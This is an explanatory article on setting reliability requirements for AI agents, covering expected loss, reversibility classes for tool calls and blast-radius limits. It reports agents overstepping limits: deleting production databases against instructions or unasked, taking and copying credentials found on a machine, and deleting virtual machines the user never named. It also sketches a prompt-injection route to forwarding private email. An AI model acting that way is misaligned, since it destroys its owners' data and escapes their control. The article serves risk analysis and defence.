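# Setting reliability requirements for AI agents whose errors can be irreversible or very costly

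## Why an average error rate can mislead

A reliability requirement for an AI agent states how often the agent may fail at a job, and in which ways, before its owner should withdraw it. Engineers have written such requirements for aircraft, reactors and railway signals for decades, but the practice is new for agents. Developers usually publish an agent's success rate, the share of test tasks it completed correctly. This rate is a fair guide when all mistakes do about the same harm, but a poor one when a few of the possible mistakes, such as deleting records, sending money or disclosing private information, do far more harm than the rest and cannot be undone.

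An agent is a language model that software connects to tools, so that it can act on files, databases, accounts or people as well as produce text. A tool call is one action that the agent requests and software carries out. For example, the model writes a request to refund an order, and the payment system makes the refund. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzes how people use the company's models, uses a similar definition and takes the single tool call as one of its units. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, counts the surrounding software as part of the agent system, which is sensible because that software determines which tools the model has.

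An error rate is the share of an agent's tasks or actions that go wrong. It needs a stated unit, because one failed task in a hundred can mean one bad tool call in a thousand if each task takes ten calls. An error rate also doesn't measure severity, which is how much harm an error does. A reply in the wrong format and a deleted database each count as one error. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the usual tests of agents for this, and cites a real case in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

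### Two agents with the same error rate

A hypothetical company uses an agent to handle 250,000 customer-service cases a year. The agent reads and edits records, issues refunds, sends external email and deletes accounts. The company has to choose between two versions of the agent, and each gets 1% of cases wrong, or 2,500 a year.

In version A, every error costs $20, roughly what it costs to have a clerk correct the record. In version B, one error a year costs $2 million and the rest cost $10 each. The $2 million error might be deleting a large client's accounts, along with the history that the client needed.

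The obvious way to bring cost into the comparison is expected loss, which is each possible loss multiplied by its probability, then summed:

expected loss = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

Here p is the probability of an event and d is the damage it does. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, in an online engineering textbook, gives probability times consequence as an often-used definition of risk, with a unit such as euros per year. For version A, the sum is 0.01 × $20, which is 20 cents a case, or $50,000 over the year. Version B's ordinary errors add up to about 10 cents a case. Its one costly error has a probability of 1 in 250,000 per case and adds $8 a case. Version B's total loss over the year is $2,024,990, about forty times version A's, although the two have the same error rate.

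The costly error accounts for 0.04% of version B's errors but almost 99% of its cost. A loss distribution like this, in which rare, very large losses make up much of the total, is called heavy-tailed.

Lowering the error rate may not prevent such a loss. Suppose engineers remove nearly all of version B's $10 errors and bring its success rate to 99.999%. The agent now makes two or three errors a year, and if the deletion is still one of them, the company loses $2 million. *New Paper* (Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan) suggests that for high-stakes autonomous work, somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy would be enough for the nature of an agent's failures to stop mattering, but for an agent like version B it can still matter at 99.999%.

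Suppose the company knows none of these costs in advance and runs a trial of both versions on 500 cases drawn at random from a year's traffic. Its staff check every outcome and work out the cost of each error. Each version will make about five errors. The sample has a 0.2% chance (500 in 250,000) of including version B's costly case, so the staff will almost certainly see only $10 errors from version B. They would project a loss of about $25,000 a year, half that of version A, and a manager who relied on the trial would choose version B.

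A trial ten times as large would still have a 98% chance of missing the costly case. Live operation can also mislead. If costly errors average one a year over the long run and occur independently, about 37% of years will have none, so the company could run version B for a year without one and be falsely reassured.

Version B saves the company about $25,000 a year on ordinary errors, so one $2 million error cancels eighty years of savings. Version B is therefore cheaper only if that error happens less often than once in eighty years, or once in 20 million cases. A trial of 500 cases cannot distinguish an agent that makes this error every year from one that makes it once a century, because the staff would most likely see no such error from either.

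The comparison has two separate faults: error counts ignore cost, and small samples miss rare, costly errors. Correcting one does not correct the other. The company's staff worked out the cost of every error they found and still ranked the versions the wrong way round, because their sample did not include the costly error. A complete log of version B's year would include all 2,500 errors, but if nobody recorded what each one cost, the company could still calculate only a 1% error rate from it. Missing costs are the easier problem, because a company can learn a good deal about how severe errors could be from what the agent is able to do, before it has failed even once. Dealing with rare errors requires either far more data than a trial supplies or limits on the agent that prevent the costly error.

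The error rate is useful when the worst error costs no more than the average one. In version A, every error costs $20, so the annual loss is exactly $20 times the number of errors, and even a 500-case trial gives a rough estimate of it. But a buyer who sees only a 1% error rate can't tell whether all the errors cost the same.

### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Risk analysts in the nuclear industry dealt with rare, very large losses long before there were AI agents. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a list of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence, and the risk is the whole list. This list is short for the two versions of the invented agent.

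| Version | Scenario | Errors a year | Cost of each | Errors a year that cost at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary mistake | 2,500 | $20 | 2,500 |
| B | Ordinary mistake | 2,499 | $10 | 2,500 |
| B | Deletion of a large client's accounts | 1 | $2,000,000 | 1 |

The last column follows a step in Kaplan and Garrick's paper, which sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their likelihoods starting from the worst. Each total is the likelihood of losing at least that much, and a plot of the totals is called the risk curve. The curves show a difference between the two versions that the error rate doesn't show. Version A's curve falls to zero just above $20, while Version B's falls to one error a year just above $10 and then stays level up to $2 million.

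Kaplan and Garrick object to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" and prefer "probability and consequence", although Rabanser and colleagues attribute the product to their paper. Kaplan and Garrick argue that with a single scenario, multiplication equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. With many scenarios, it reduces the risk curve to its mean, and they consider a single number "not a big enough concept" for risk. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for NASA Managers and Practitioners* (Stamatelatos, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2002) likewise treats expected value as a summary of risk, not as its general definition.

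The objection applies to the invented agent too, even though expected loss did reveal the problem with version B. An agent that wasted $8.10 on each of its 250,000 cases would have the same expected loss as version B. Its owner would notice within days and could repair it or budget for the waste. Version B's owner would see nothing unusual until the agent lost $2 million, which a small company might not survive. Equal averages can hide this difference, so analysts also use measures of the worst outcomes, such as value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR).

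Scenarios belong in the definition because events can be more harmful in combination than alone. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that several likely and nearly harmless events can combine to cause a severe accident, and that such combinations are often more damaging to safety than a single unlikely catastrophe. For example, an agent might open the wrong record when two customers have similar names, which does no harm by itself. If it then receives a valid request to delete an account, it deletes the wrong customer's account because that record is still open. Someone who graded each step separately might dismiss the first as trivial.

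No list of scenarios is complete, as critics of early reactor studies stressed. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a line for "other", meaning every scenario nobody has thought of, and giving it a probability too. Some evidence for estimating that probability is always available, because no such scenario has happened yet. If one had, it would have its own line. The probability should probably be higher for an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language and combines its tools freely than for a valve. An incomplete list is not in itself a reason to reject the agent, because the list for the alternative is incomplete too. Kaplan and Garrick made this point about reactors, and it also applies to the clerks whom the hypothetical agent would replace, since they can delete the wrong account too.

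The example measures every loss in dollars for simplicity, but the definition does not require this. Damage can have several dimensions, such as lives and property, and for an agent it will often make sense to measure the disclosure of private information separately from financial losses.

Safety-critical engineering, which deals with systems whose failures can kill, keeps likelihood and consequence separate because the consequence of a failure determines how unlikely it has to be. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), US Federal Aviation Administration guidance for manufacturers of large airplanes, starts from the effects of each possible failure and derives the highest acceptable probability from them. A failure with minor effects may have a probability on the order of one in a thousand per flight hour, while the limit for a catastrophic failure is on the order of one in a billion.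 Nobody could derive such limits from an average failure rate across all the systems on board, or from a single number that multiplies likelihood by consequence.

Keeping probability and consequence separate also stops a weak estimate of one from spoiling a strong estimate of the other. The company in the example can find out what its agent's delete tool could destroy by reading the permissions and checking the backups. It will have much more trouble estimating how often the agent will misuse the tool. Kaplan and Garrick reserve the word "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and use "probability" for a degree of belief. For an error that has never happened, a degree of belief may be all anyone has. If the company multiplies probability by consequence at the outset, a hopeful guess about the probability can make any consequence look small.

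Setting a requirement therefore starts with severity. The agent's owner grades each action by whether anyone can undo it and how far one mistake can spread, then decides which consequence to plan for, considering the evidence on how severe agents' errors are. Next, the owner chooses a measure that accounts for rare large losses and uses it to set a permitted failure rate for each action, or forbids the action. Testing follows, and if the agent cannot meet the requirement, the owner redesigns the deployment so that it needs less reliability.

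## Grading each action by whether it can be undone

The company in the example grades each of its agent's actions by asking who could correct a mistake, what records they would need and how long they would have. The answers depend mostly on backups, permissions and payment rules.

### Listing the agent's actions

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. A program called a server provides the tools, and the application that runs the model can request a list of them. Under MCP's official schema, each entry in the list has a name and a definition of the tool's arguments, which are the values the agent fills in, such as an account number or an amount. An entry can also include a plain-language description and a few safety hints.

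This list is only a starting point. Grades can go out of date because a server can change its tools later. The protocol has a notification for such changes. A tool's description may also omit some of what its code does. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) therefore recommends that developers state whenever a tool changes data or sends it elsewhere, and that the connecting software vet each tool before the model can use it.

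Names and descriptions are a poor guide to which tools are dangerous. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched 1,000 code repositories from MCP's official registry for destructive tools, meaning those that could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Their search program relied on verbs, descriptions, hints and signs of a confirmation step. When they listed every tool in 40 of the repositories, they found that the program had missed 83% of the destructive ones. Somebody who knows the systems has to find out what each tool does, preferably by running it on test data.

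Some actions don't appear in a tool list. When an agent chats with customers, for example, each reply is a message to an outsider, even though no separate tool sends it. A single tool that runs database commands can look up one customer's record or delete every record, so the company should grade each call (the tool together with its arguments) rather than the tool alone.

### Five classes of reversibility

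In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort calls into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each.

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1 | Restorable | Writing back the recorded prior state | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action, at a bounded cost, that leads to an acceptable state | Ask first, or stay within an approved budget |
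| R3 | Hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or effort without a clear limit | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing works | Never act without authorization |

A call counts as restorable only if it meets three conditions. First, a version history or a copy made beforehand must contain the full prior state. Second, the actor that made the mistake must already be authorized to restore that state without help. Third, no one outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

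Suppose the agent overwrites a customer's phone number. If the log records that the number changed at 2:02 p.m. but doesn't include the old number, the edit fails the first condition. If the log includes the old number but only an administrator can restore it, the edit fails the second. If a courier has already called the new number, the edit fails the third.

The grader assumes that the tool does exactly what the agent asked, and considers valid requests that the agent should not have made, such as a refund to the wrong customer. The company has to check separately for faults in the tool itself, such as a bug that pays every refund twice. A call with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and an ungraded call counts as R4.

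### Undoing, compensating and disclosing

Undoing an action restores the earlier state, while compensating for it leaves a difference that somebody has agreed to accept, usually at some loss. Waghmare and Sufi found a small example in SQLite, a widely used database program. Deleting a newly created table normally returned the database to its original contents. But when the table used automatic numbering, SQLite also created an internal table, which remained, empty, after the deletion. The leftover table does little harm, but the database no longer matches its original state, so they put table creation in R2.

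The distinction is much older than AI agents. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) connects it to the saga, a 1987 idea from database research. A saga divides a long process into steps and gives each one a compensating step, which the system runs if the process fails later.

Compensation may work in only one direction. If the agent charges a customer by mistake, the company can refund the money on its own authority. If the agent refunds a customer by mistake, the company has to ask for the money back, and the customer may refuse or have spent it. A mistaken charge is therefore usually R2 and a mistaken refund R3. The company can move small refunds into R2 by deciding in advance to write off mistakes up to a fixed amount, because it has then accepted a limit on the loss. Even a refunded charge can still have harmed the customer, for instance by overdrawing their bank account.

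Disclosure is different because it changes what someone knows. The company can delete a message from its server, and perhaps from the recipient's mailbox, but it can't remove the contents from the recipient's memory or from copies it doesn't control. Compensation doesn't work reliably, since the harm depends on what the recipient does next. Waghmare and Sufi let an owner lower a tool's class after documenting a reason, such as a new backup, unless the tool discloses information.

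Under this grading scheme, if a change to a record triggers an incidental automatic notice, the action's class depends only on the change. This seems too lenient for a customer-service agent. If the agent enters the wrong email address in a record, the next notice may send a customer's order details to a stranger.

Researchers disagree about how to grade sending an email. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, likewise counts a cancellation message as compensation for a mistaken notification. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong opening hours, but achieves little if it contained another customer's payment history. An agent that writes its own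 emails can make either mistake with the same tool, so R4 is the safer grade.

Reversibility and severity need separate grades, because an R4 action isn't necessarily serious. Nobody can unsend a misspelled greeting, for example, but the mistake hardly matters. A compensable action can still do great harm before the compensation arrives.

### Other grading schemes

Before an agent's call runs, the system described in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for a way to reverse it. A person first records how each tool's effects could be reversed, using five tiers. The first is for tools with an exact inverse, and the second is for tools whose effects are reversible while a stated condition holds. The third is for effects that can be compensated for at a named loss. The last two are for irreversible effects. One covers tools that use up something irreplaceable, such as a single-use certificate,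 and the other covers effects that leave the system, such as an email.

MCP's hints are simpler. They are four yes-or-no labels that a server can attach to a tool:

- The read-only hint means that the tool doesn't modify its environment.
- The destructive hint means that it may make destructive changes and doesn't only add things.
- The idempotent hint means that repeating the same call has no additional effect.
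- The open-world hint means that the tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does.

The table below shows roughly how the schemes correspond. The last column is Waghmare and Sufi's own conversion of the hints into their classes.

| Waghmare and Sufi | Kang and colleagues | Zhai and colleagues | MCP hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No tier needed | Idempotent | Read-only |
| R1 | Exact inverse, or reversible under a condition | Reversible | Not destructive, closed world |
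| R2 | Compensation | Compensable | None |
| R3 | None | None | Destructive, closed world |
| R4 | Consumption, or external effect | Irreversible | Open world, not read-only |

Only Waghmare and Sufi have a separate class for recovery that depends on another person. This class is useful to a company whose agent can delete an account but needs a database administrator to restore it. Labeling the deletion simply reversible or irreversible would leave out either the wait for the administrator or the fact that the account can be restored.

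"Idempotent" is a confusing name for the harmless class. Zhai and colleagues define it as leaving the world unchanged, but their formula requires only that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is also true of deleting an account. MCP uses the word in the formula's sense, to mark calls that are safe to retry, so a company that took the idempotent hint to mean "harmless" could approve deletions by mistake.

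Kang and colleagues also turn the tiers into a score from 0 to 1. Each entry has a weight w for the curator's confidence in it, and compensation also has a loss weight.

- Exact inverse: w
- Reversible under a condition: w if the condition holds, otherwise 0
- Compensation: w × (1 − loss weight)
- Consumption or external effect: 0

A sequence of calls gets the score of its weakest step, and the system's strictest setting blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80. Suppose the customer-service agent edits a record, which scores 0.99, and then issues a refund with w = 0.95 and a loss weight of 0.2. The refund scores 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, so the sequence scores 0.76 and is blocked. If the agent also sends an email, which can't be undone, the sequence scores 0. Averaging the three steps would give 0.58 and hide the fact that one is irreversible.

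The score can look more exact than it is. The weights are a curator's judgments, so 0.99 doesn't mean 99 restorations in 100 succeed. Kang and colleagues call the recovery path a hypothesis, and their system doesn't test it. Their guide also tells curators to check for an exact inverse first and stop at the first match, so a curator grading a tool that edits a record and emails the customer could stop at the edit and never enter the email. Waghmare and Sufi's rule of grading by the worst effect avoids this.

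Zhai and colleagues summarize a whole task with a reversibility ratio, the share of its tools that are harmless or exactly reversible. If the customer-service agent has one tool each for reading, editing, refunds, email and deletion, and edits are reversible, its ratio is 2/5. Like the error rate, the ratio counts items without weighing how much harm each can do, so it would still be 2/5 if the deletion tool could erase only a draft.

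Their more useful argument is that better planning can't make up for an irreversible step once the agent has taken it. They tested this by changing a user's request halfway through a simulated task. When all the tools were harmless or reversible, their partial rollback method scored 0.19 points lower on a five-point scale than an agent that knew the final request from the start. When some tools were not reversible, the gap was between 0.44 and 0.77 points, though it didn't grow steadily as the share of reversible tools fell. The researchers simulated the tools and assigned each tool's reversibility class themselves, so the effect may differ in size in real systems.

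### What MCP hints leave out

A tool that isn't destructive in MCP's sense may still do something irreversible. The schema contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, and sending an email or a payment only adds something. A developer could honestly label a tool that does either as non-destructive.

Waghmare and Sufi graded 536 tools on 20 servers, then compared their grades with the hints. Of these tools, 481 had usable hints. The converted hints differed from the grades for 118 tools, or about a quarter, giving a higher class for 85 and a lower one for 33. The 118 include all 13 compensable tools with usable hints, because the conversion never produces R2. Ten tools graded R4 had a read-only hint. If a company required approval for R2 and above, using the hints instead of the registry would remove the requirement for 20 tools and add it for 41. Neither set of labels is a verified standard,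 so a difference does not necessarily mean the hint is wrong.

Many tools have no hints. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally installed servers at random and got 195 to run. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no hints, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers. Software that follows the protocol's defaults treats an unlabeled tool as potentially destructive and open to the outside world. But much software ignores the labels. Yao and colleagues studied 41 applications and developer kits that connect agents to tools, and a destructive hint changed nothing in 39 of them.

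Hints can also be false. A Model Context Protocol blog post (2026) warns that a server can claim to be read-only and delete files anyway. The company can use hints from its own developers to draft its grades, but shouldn't lower a grade because of a hint from a server it has no reason to trust.

### Arguments and context

Waghmare and Sufi give each tool a base class for its broadest effect, then add rules that lower the class for particular arguments. Each rule has to describe a narrow form of argument that is safe, because a command with no obviously dangerous word can still be unsafe. For example, a database command that starts with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, may call a function that changes data. An unexpected argument leaves the tool in its base class.

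Details like these are easy to miss. During the review of the registry, an AI assistant suggested R0 for a tool that searches a web page because it overlooked an optional argument that saves the results to a file. Waghmare and Sufi's software later passed all 738 checks of its rules, but they derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks confirm that the software applies the rules as written but can't reveal a mistake in the rules.

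A call's grade can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Model Context Protocol gives the example of an email search tool, whose risk depends on the agent's other tools. If the agent can also read text written by strangers and send messages out, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes it find private emails and forward them. Even fetching a web page can send data out, because the address the agent requests can contain data that then reaches whoever runs the site. Once the agent has read data in a session, Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore raises to R4 any call in that session that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list.

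### Later work and expiring undo windows

Restoring a backup can erase later work even when the restore runs correctly. Waghmare and Sufi showed this with small text files, which they edited as an agent would and then tried to restore, in some cases after a second writer had changed the file. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the second writer's work in all eight of those cases. A second procedure restored the copy only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit, so it left all eight files alone. A third procedure, which merged the versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the later work in the four files where the changes were in separate paragraphs. It made no change in the other four, where both edits were on the same line.

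They found similar problems with Git, the program that most software developers use to record versions of their code. Its standard method for undoing a commit (a saved set of changes) worked in the ordinary case. But after a colleague had added another commit, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. It also lost the markers that Git keeps during an unfinished merge. The registry had graded the commit tool R1, and that grade now needs conditions.

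In the SQLite experiments, somebody added a row to a table that the agent had created, and deleting the table then erased the row. The database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compared those two states would have passed despite the loss. When the company rehearses a recovery, it should therefore check both that the mistake is gone and that everyone's later work is still there.

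These experiments were small, with two to four versions of each file or database, and the researchers chose the scenarios to test particular claims. The experiments show that the failures can happen but don't estimate how often. The later changes also came one at a time, so the experiments didn't test what happens when a colleague saves a change during the restoration.

Most ways of undoing an action also expire. SQLite can cancel changes with a ROLLBACK command, but only until the program commits them, which makes them permanent. The database tool in the experiments committed each update before it reported back to the agent, so it was too late to roll back by the time anyone could notice a mistake. Recovery worked only when the researchers had saved the old value beforehand. They restored it only if nobody had changed the row since, to avoid overwriting later work.

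Web browsers have a similar limit. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a tab that contained unsaved text in a simple form, reopening it restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. After a full restart, the text was lost in Chromium and Firefox too. Whether closing a tab can be undone thus depends on the browser and on whether it has been restarted since.

For the customer-service agent, a deletion is recoverable only if

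time until someone notices + time to restore < time the company keeps the data

Suppose the company keeps deleted accounts for 30 days. A customer who logs in every three months may not report a missing account until day 80, so the company can't rely on complaints. It would need to check every deletion in time to restore the account before day 30. The sooner it restores an account, the less work done since the deletion the restoration can damage.

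### How far to trust the grades

Waghmare and Sufi's registry suggests that tools tend to fall at the two ends of the scale. Of its 536 tools, 62.1% are in R0, 21.5% are in R4, and 16.4% are in the three classes between them. More than half of the tools that change anything are in R4.

These percentages describe one collection of tools. The researchers didn't choose the servers at random, and they drafted the grades with help from AI. A tool's base class reflects the worst it can do, so a database tool can count as R4 even if an agent uses it almost entirely for reading. The 21.5% therefore doesn't measure what share of agents' actions are irreversible or how often agents make irreversible mistakes.

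A review of 150 of the grades gives some idea of how reliable they are. Sufi, one of the two authors, was the only reviewer and mostly approved, in batches, ratings that an AI had proposed. Two tools went unrated for lack of evidence. Of the other 148, 75 received the same rating as in the registry, 67 a higher one and six a lower one.

| Registry class | Tools rated | Ratings that matched |
|---|---|---|
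| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

At the two ends of the scale, 58 of 68 ratings matched, but only 17 of 80 matched in the middle. Tools in the middle made up a much larger share of the sample than of the registry. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the overall match from 51% to about 74%. Neither figure measures accuracy, because the reviewer was not independent and nobody has established the correct ratings.

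R1 is the class that lets an agent change things without asking, so the review's most important result for an owner is that the reviewer kept only one of 31 R1 grades and raised the other 30. Many differences across the review came from assumptions about who could perform the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change. Such questions can rarely be answered from a tool's documentation, but the company that runs the tool can answer them. It should start each call in a higher class and move it down to R1 only after someone has restored the data using the agent's own permissions.

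Answers seem to be more consistent when the question is coarser. Yao and colleagues had two AI models decide whether each tool was destructive, and the models agreed on 89% of tools. Two people then labeled a sample together, and their answer matched the models' for 51 of the 56 tools they felt sure about. In the other five cases, the models were more cautious. The two studies used different tools and procedures, so they are only loosely comparable, but the results suggest identifying the clearly harmless calls first and spending most of the effort on the rest.

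### Grades for the customer-service agent

The hypothetical company keeps old versions of records for 90 days, and the agent's account can restore them. It keeps deleted accounts for 30 days, but only an administrator can restore them. It writes off mistaken refunds of up to $100 each.

| Call | What happens after a mistake | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Read a record | Nothing changes, although the agent could later disclose what it read | R0 |
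| Edit an internal note | The agent's account can restore the old version within 90 days, if nobody has edited the note since | R1 |
| Change a subscription plan | The next invoice may be too high, and the company can refund the difference | R2 |
| Change a customer's email address | The next automatic notice may reach a stranger | R4 |
| Refund up to $100 | The company writes off the money | R2 |
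| Refund more than $100 | The company has to ask the customer to return the money | R3 |
| Send an external email | The recipient may already have read it | R4 |
| Delete an account, if staff check every deletion in time | An administrator can restore the account, but the customer loses access in the meantime | R3 |
| Delete an account without such a check | The data may be gone before anyone notices | R4 |
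| Make any call not listed here | Nobody has worked out the consequences | R4 |

The tool for editing records appears in three classes, so a single grade for it would be either too strict for notes or too lenient for email addresses. The two rows for deletion cover the same tool and agent, and the company can move from the lower row to the upper one by assigning someone to check deletions, without making the agent more accurate.

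The classes aren't enough to decide how much freedom the agent should have. If the company followed the suggested policy literally, a person would have to authorize every email, including thousands of routine replies that could do little harm. The table also gives a mistaken $100 refund the same grade whether the agent makes it once or repeats it 10,000 times overnight, at a cost of $1 million.

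## Working out how far one mistake can spread

The overnight loss of $1 million in mistaken refunds depends on how much the agent can refund in one call, how quickly it can repeat the call and how long it runs before someone stops it. These factors, which the reversibility classes leave out, combine with the agent's permissions to determine its blast radius, the most that one mistake can affect. Here, a mistake that the agent repeats a thousand times for the same reason still counts as one.

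The term "blast radius" comes from explosives and spread to AI agents from cloud computing. Engineers who run large online services often split them into isolated cells, each running a complete copy of the service for some of the customers. If a service has twenty equal cells, a bad update to one cell affects about 5% of customers. As long as the cells really are separate, the engineers know that limit without having to predict the fault. An agent's owner can sometimes work out a similar limit.

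### Reach, speed, time and reactions

The owner should start by listing everything the agent's credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let it into other systems) permit, including what its task never requires. The list should also cover credentials that nobody meant the agent to have. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a new family of models, describes a case from the company's own use. An agent's job could not read its cloud files, so the agent searched hidden stores of credentials on the computer and copied some to another machine. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorized the search or the copying.

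In another case from the same report, a user allowed the agent to delete three named virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The agent couldn't find those names where it looked, so it picked three other machines without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. Some unsaved work may have been lost. The agent's permissions set the blast radius, and they covered at least three machines the user hadn't named.

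The owner next needs the highest number of actions per hour that the software will accept, because an agent stuck in a loop can work much faster than its usual pace. The owner also needs to know how long the agent could keep acting after its first mistake. This includes the time to notice the problem, find someone with the authority to intervene and cut off access.

Finally, other systems may react automatically. When the customer-service agent deletes an account, the billing system might cancel the subscription, a synchronization program might delete the customer from the marketing database, and the email system might send a farewell message. Each of these systems would be working correctly. Restoring the account may not reverse their actions, so the company has to trace what a deletion sets off.

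### Calculating a limit on refunds

Suppose the hypothetical company's payment system rejects any refund above $500 from the agent and accepts no more than 20 an hour. Staff would notice a fault and stop the agent within 8 hours. Then

largest loss = $500 × 20 × 8 = $80,000

This limit holds even if all 160 refunds are wrong, so the company doesn't need to know the agent's error rate to calculate it. The limit changes in proportion to each of the three numbers.

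| Largest refund | Refunds an hour | Hours until someone stops the agent | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 20 | 8 | $80,000 |
| $500 | 10 | 8 | $40,000 |
| $500 | 20 | 64 (Friday evening to Monday morning) | $640,000 |
| $500 | No limit, but the agent makes one a second | 8 | $14,400,000 |
| No limit | 20 | 8 | No limit |

If one in ten of the company's 250,000 cases leads to a refund, the agent makes about three refunds an hour on average. A limit of 20 leaves plenty of room for busy periods. A limit of 10 would halve the largest loss, but some customers might have to wait for their money after a bad day. Without a limit on the size or speed of refunds, the loss stops only when the payment system fails, the account runs out of money or someone intervenes. The company has not chosen how much it could lose before one of these happens, and may not know the amount.

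The 8-hour detection time is the weakest part of the calculation because it is a guess about what staff will do, whereas the payment system enforces the other two numbers. The company can avoid relying on that guess by giving the agent a refund budget that only a person can renew. With a budget of $10,000, the agent can lose at most $10,000 between renewals, however long a fault goes unnoticed, provided the person checks past refunds before renewing the budget. A daily budget that renews automatically is weaker, because a fault that runs past midnight can use up two days' budgets in a few hours, and an unnoticed fault uses up another every day.

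The calculation covers only the refunded money. If a refund also cancels an order automatically, the company has to add the cost of the cancelled orders.

### Losses that a cap cannot limit

Caps work for refunds because each refund has a known maximum cost. A cap on the number of deletions is much less useful, because an agent that can delete only one account a day could still delete the account of the large client whose loss costs $2 million. The company could withhold permission to delete large clients' accounts and cap the number of other deletions.

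The harm from disclosing customer data is harder to bound. A limit of 20 emails an hour wouldn't stop the agent from attaching the whole customer list to the first one. The company can reduce how many people a mistake affects by limiting how many records the agent reads in an hour, how large its attachments are and which addresses it writes to, but none of these limits caps the harm to each person. A single home address can put someone in serious danger if it reaches a violent former partner. The harm can also keep growing after staff have stopped the agent, so the hours in the refund formula have no equivalent here.

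Limits on where an agent can send data help most against attackers. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), Anthropic's guide for security chiefs, recommends sending all outgoing traffic through a checkpoint that the agent can't change and that allows only approved destinations. An attacker who has tricked the agent then has nowhere to receive the data. A customer-service agent, however, has to write to people outside the company. The company could restrict each email to the address in the customer's record, but the email would still go to the wrong customer if the agent had opened the wrong record.

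### Anthropic's four questions

Clinton, who is Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes four questions that the company asks before it approves a use of agents:

- What untrusted content does the agent take in? This means anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter, such as outside email or web pages.
- What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
- What is the blast radius if it is misaligned, meaning that it departs from what its owner intended?
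- What can the company observe? Staff should be able to tell the agent's actions from a user's and see them in their usual security monitoring system.

For the third question, Clinton suggests a quick estimate of "scope X severity". Scope is how much the agent could reach, from one file to the whole organization. Severity ranges from an anomaly or an annoyance to a data exposure or a true incident. Neither scale has numbers to multiply, but the estimate is a reasonable way to decide which proposals need a closer look. It leaves out speed and time, which changed the largest refund loss more than a hundredfold in the table above.

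The question about observation partly makes up for this, because monitoring shortens the time until someone intervenes. Clinton cites a report by the Ponemon Institute, a research organization, that found companies took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider. If the hypothetical company took that long to stop its agent, the limit on mistaken refunds would rise from $80,000 to about $16 million.

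Clinton also describes an agent with a small blast radius, which Anthropic built to help staff respond to security incidents. The agent could read production logs, which contained no personal information. It could also open a Slack channel, post messages and draft a document about the incident afterwards. It couldn't edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact systems outside the company. The worst outcome the reviewers could construct was that it would post some mildly sensitive log lines in an already restricted channel. Security staff could see every action within minutes.

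Clinton gives no error rate for this agent, but the argument holds without one. If every message it posted were wrong, staff would waste time during an incident, which could be serious, but the agent itself could not destroy or publish anything. However, the reviewers seem to have overlooked that it could act through other agents. After a model upgrade, it used Slack to ask another agent to write a code change, which a person then reviewed. A list of the systems an agent can reach should therefore include other agents and what they can do.

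Clinton's advice on the first question is too optimistic, because an agent can do great damage even when nobody is attacking it. Clinton writes that if an agent takes in no untrusted content, the risk specific to agents is near zero and the company should move quickly. That may be right if attacks are the only risk considered.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customers. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database, which its customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

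According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk), though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It used a token it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosted its data. Crane says nobody at PocketOS knew the token could also be used to delete volumes. Railway's software deleted the volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

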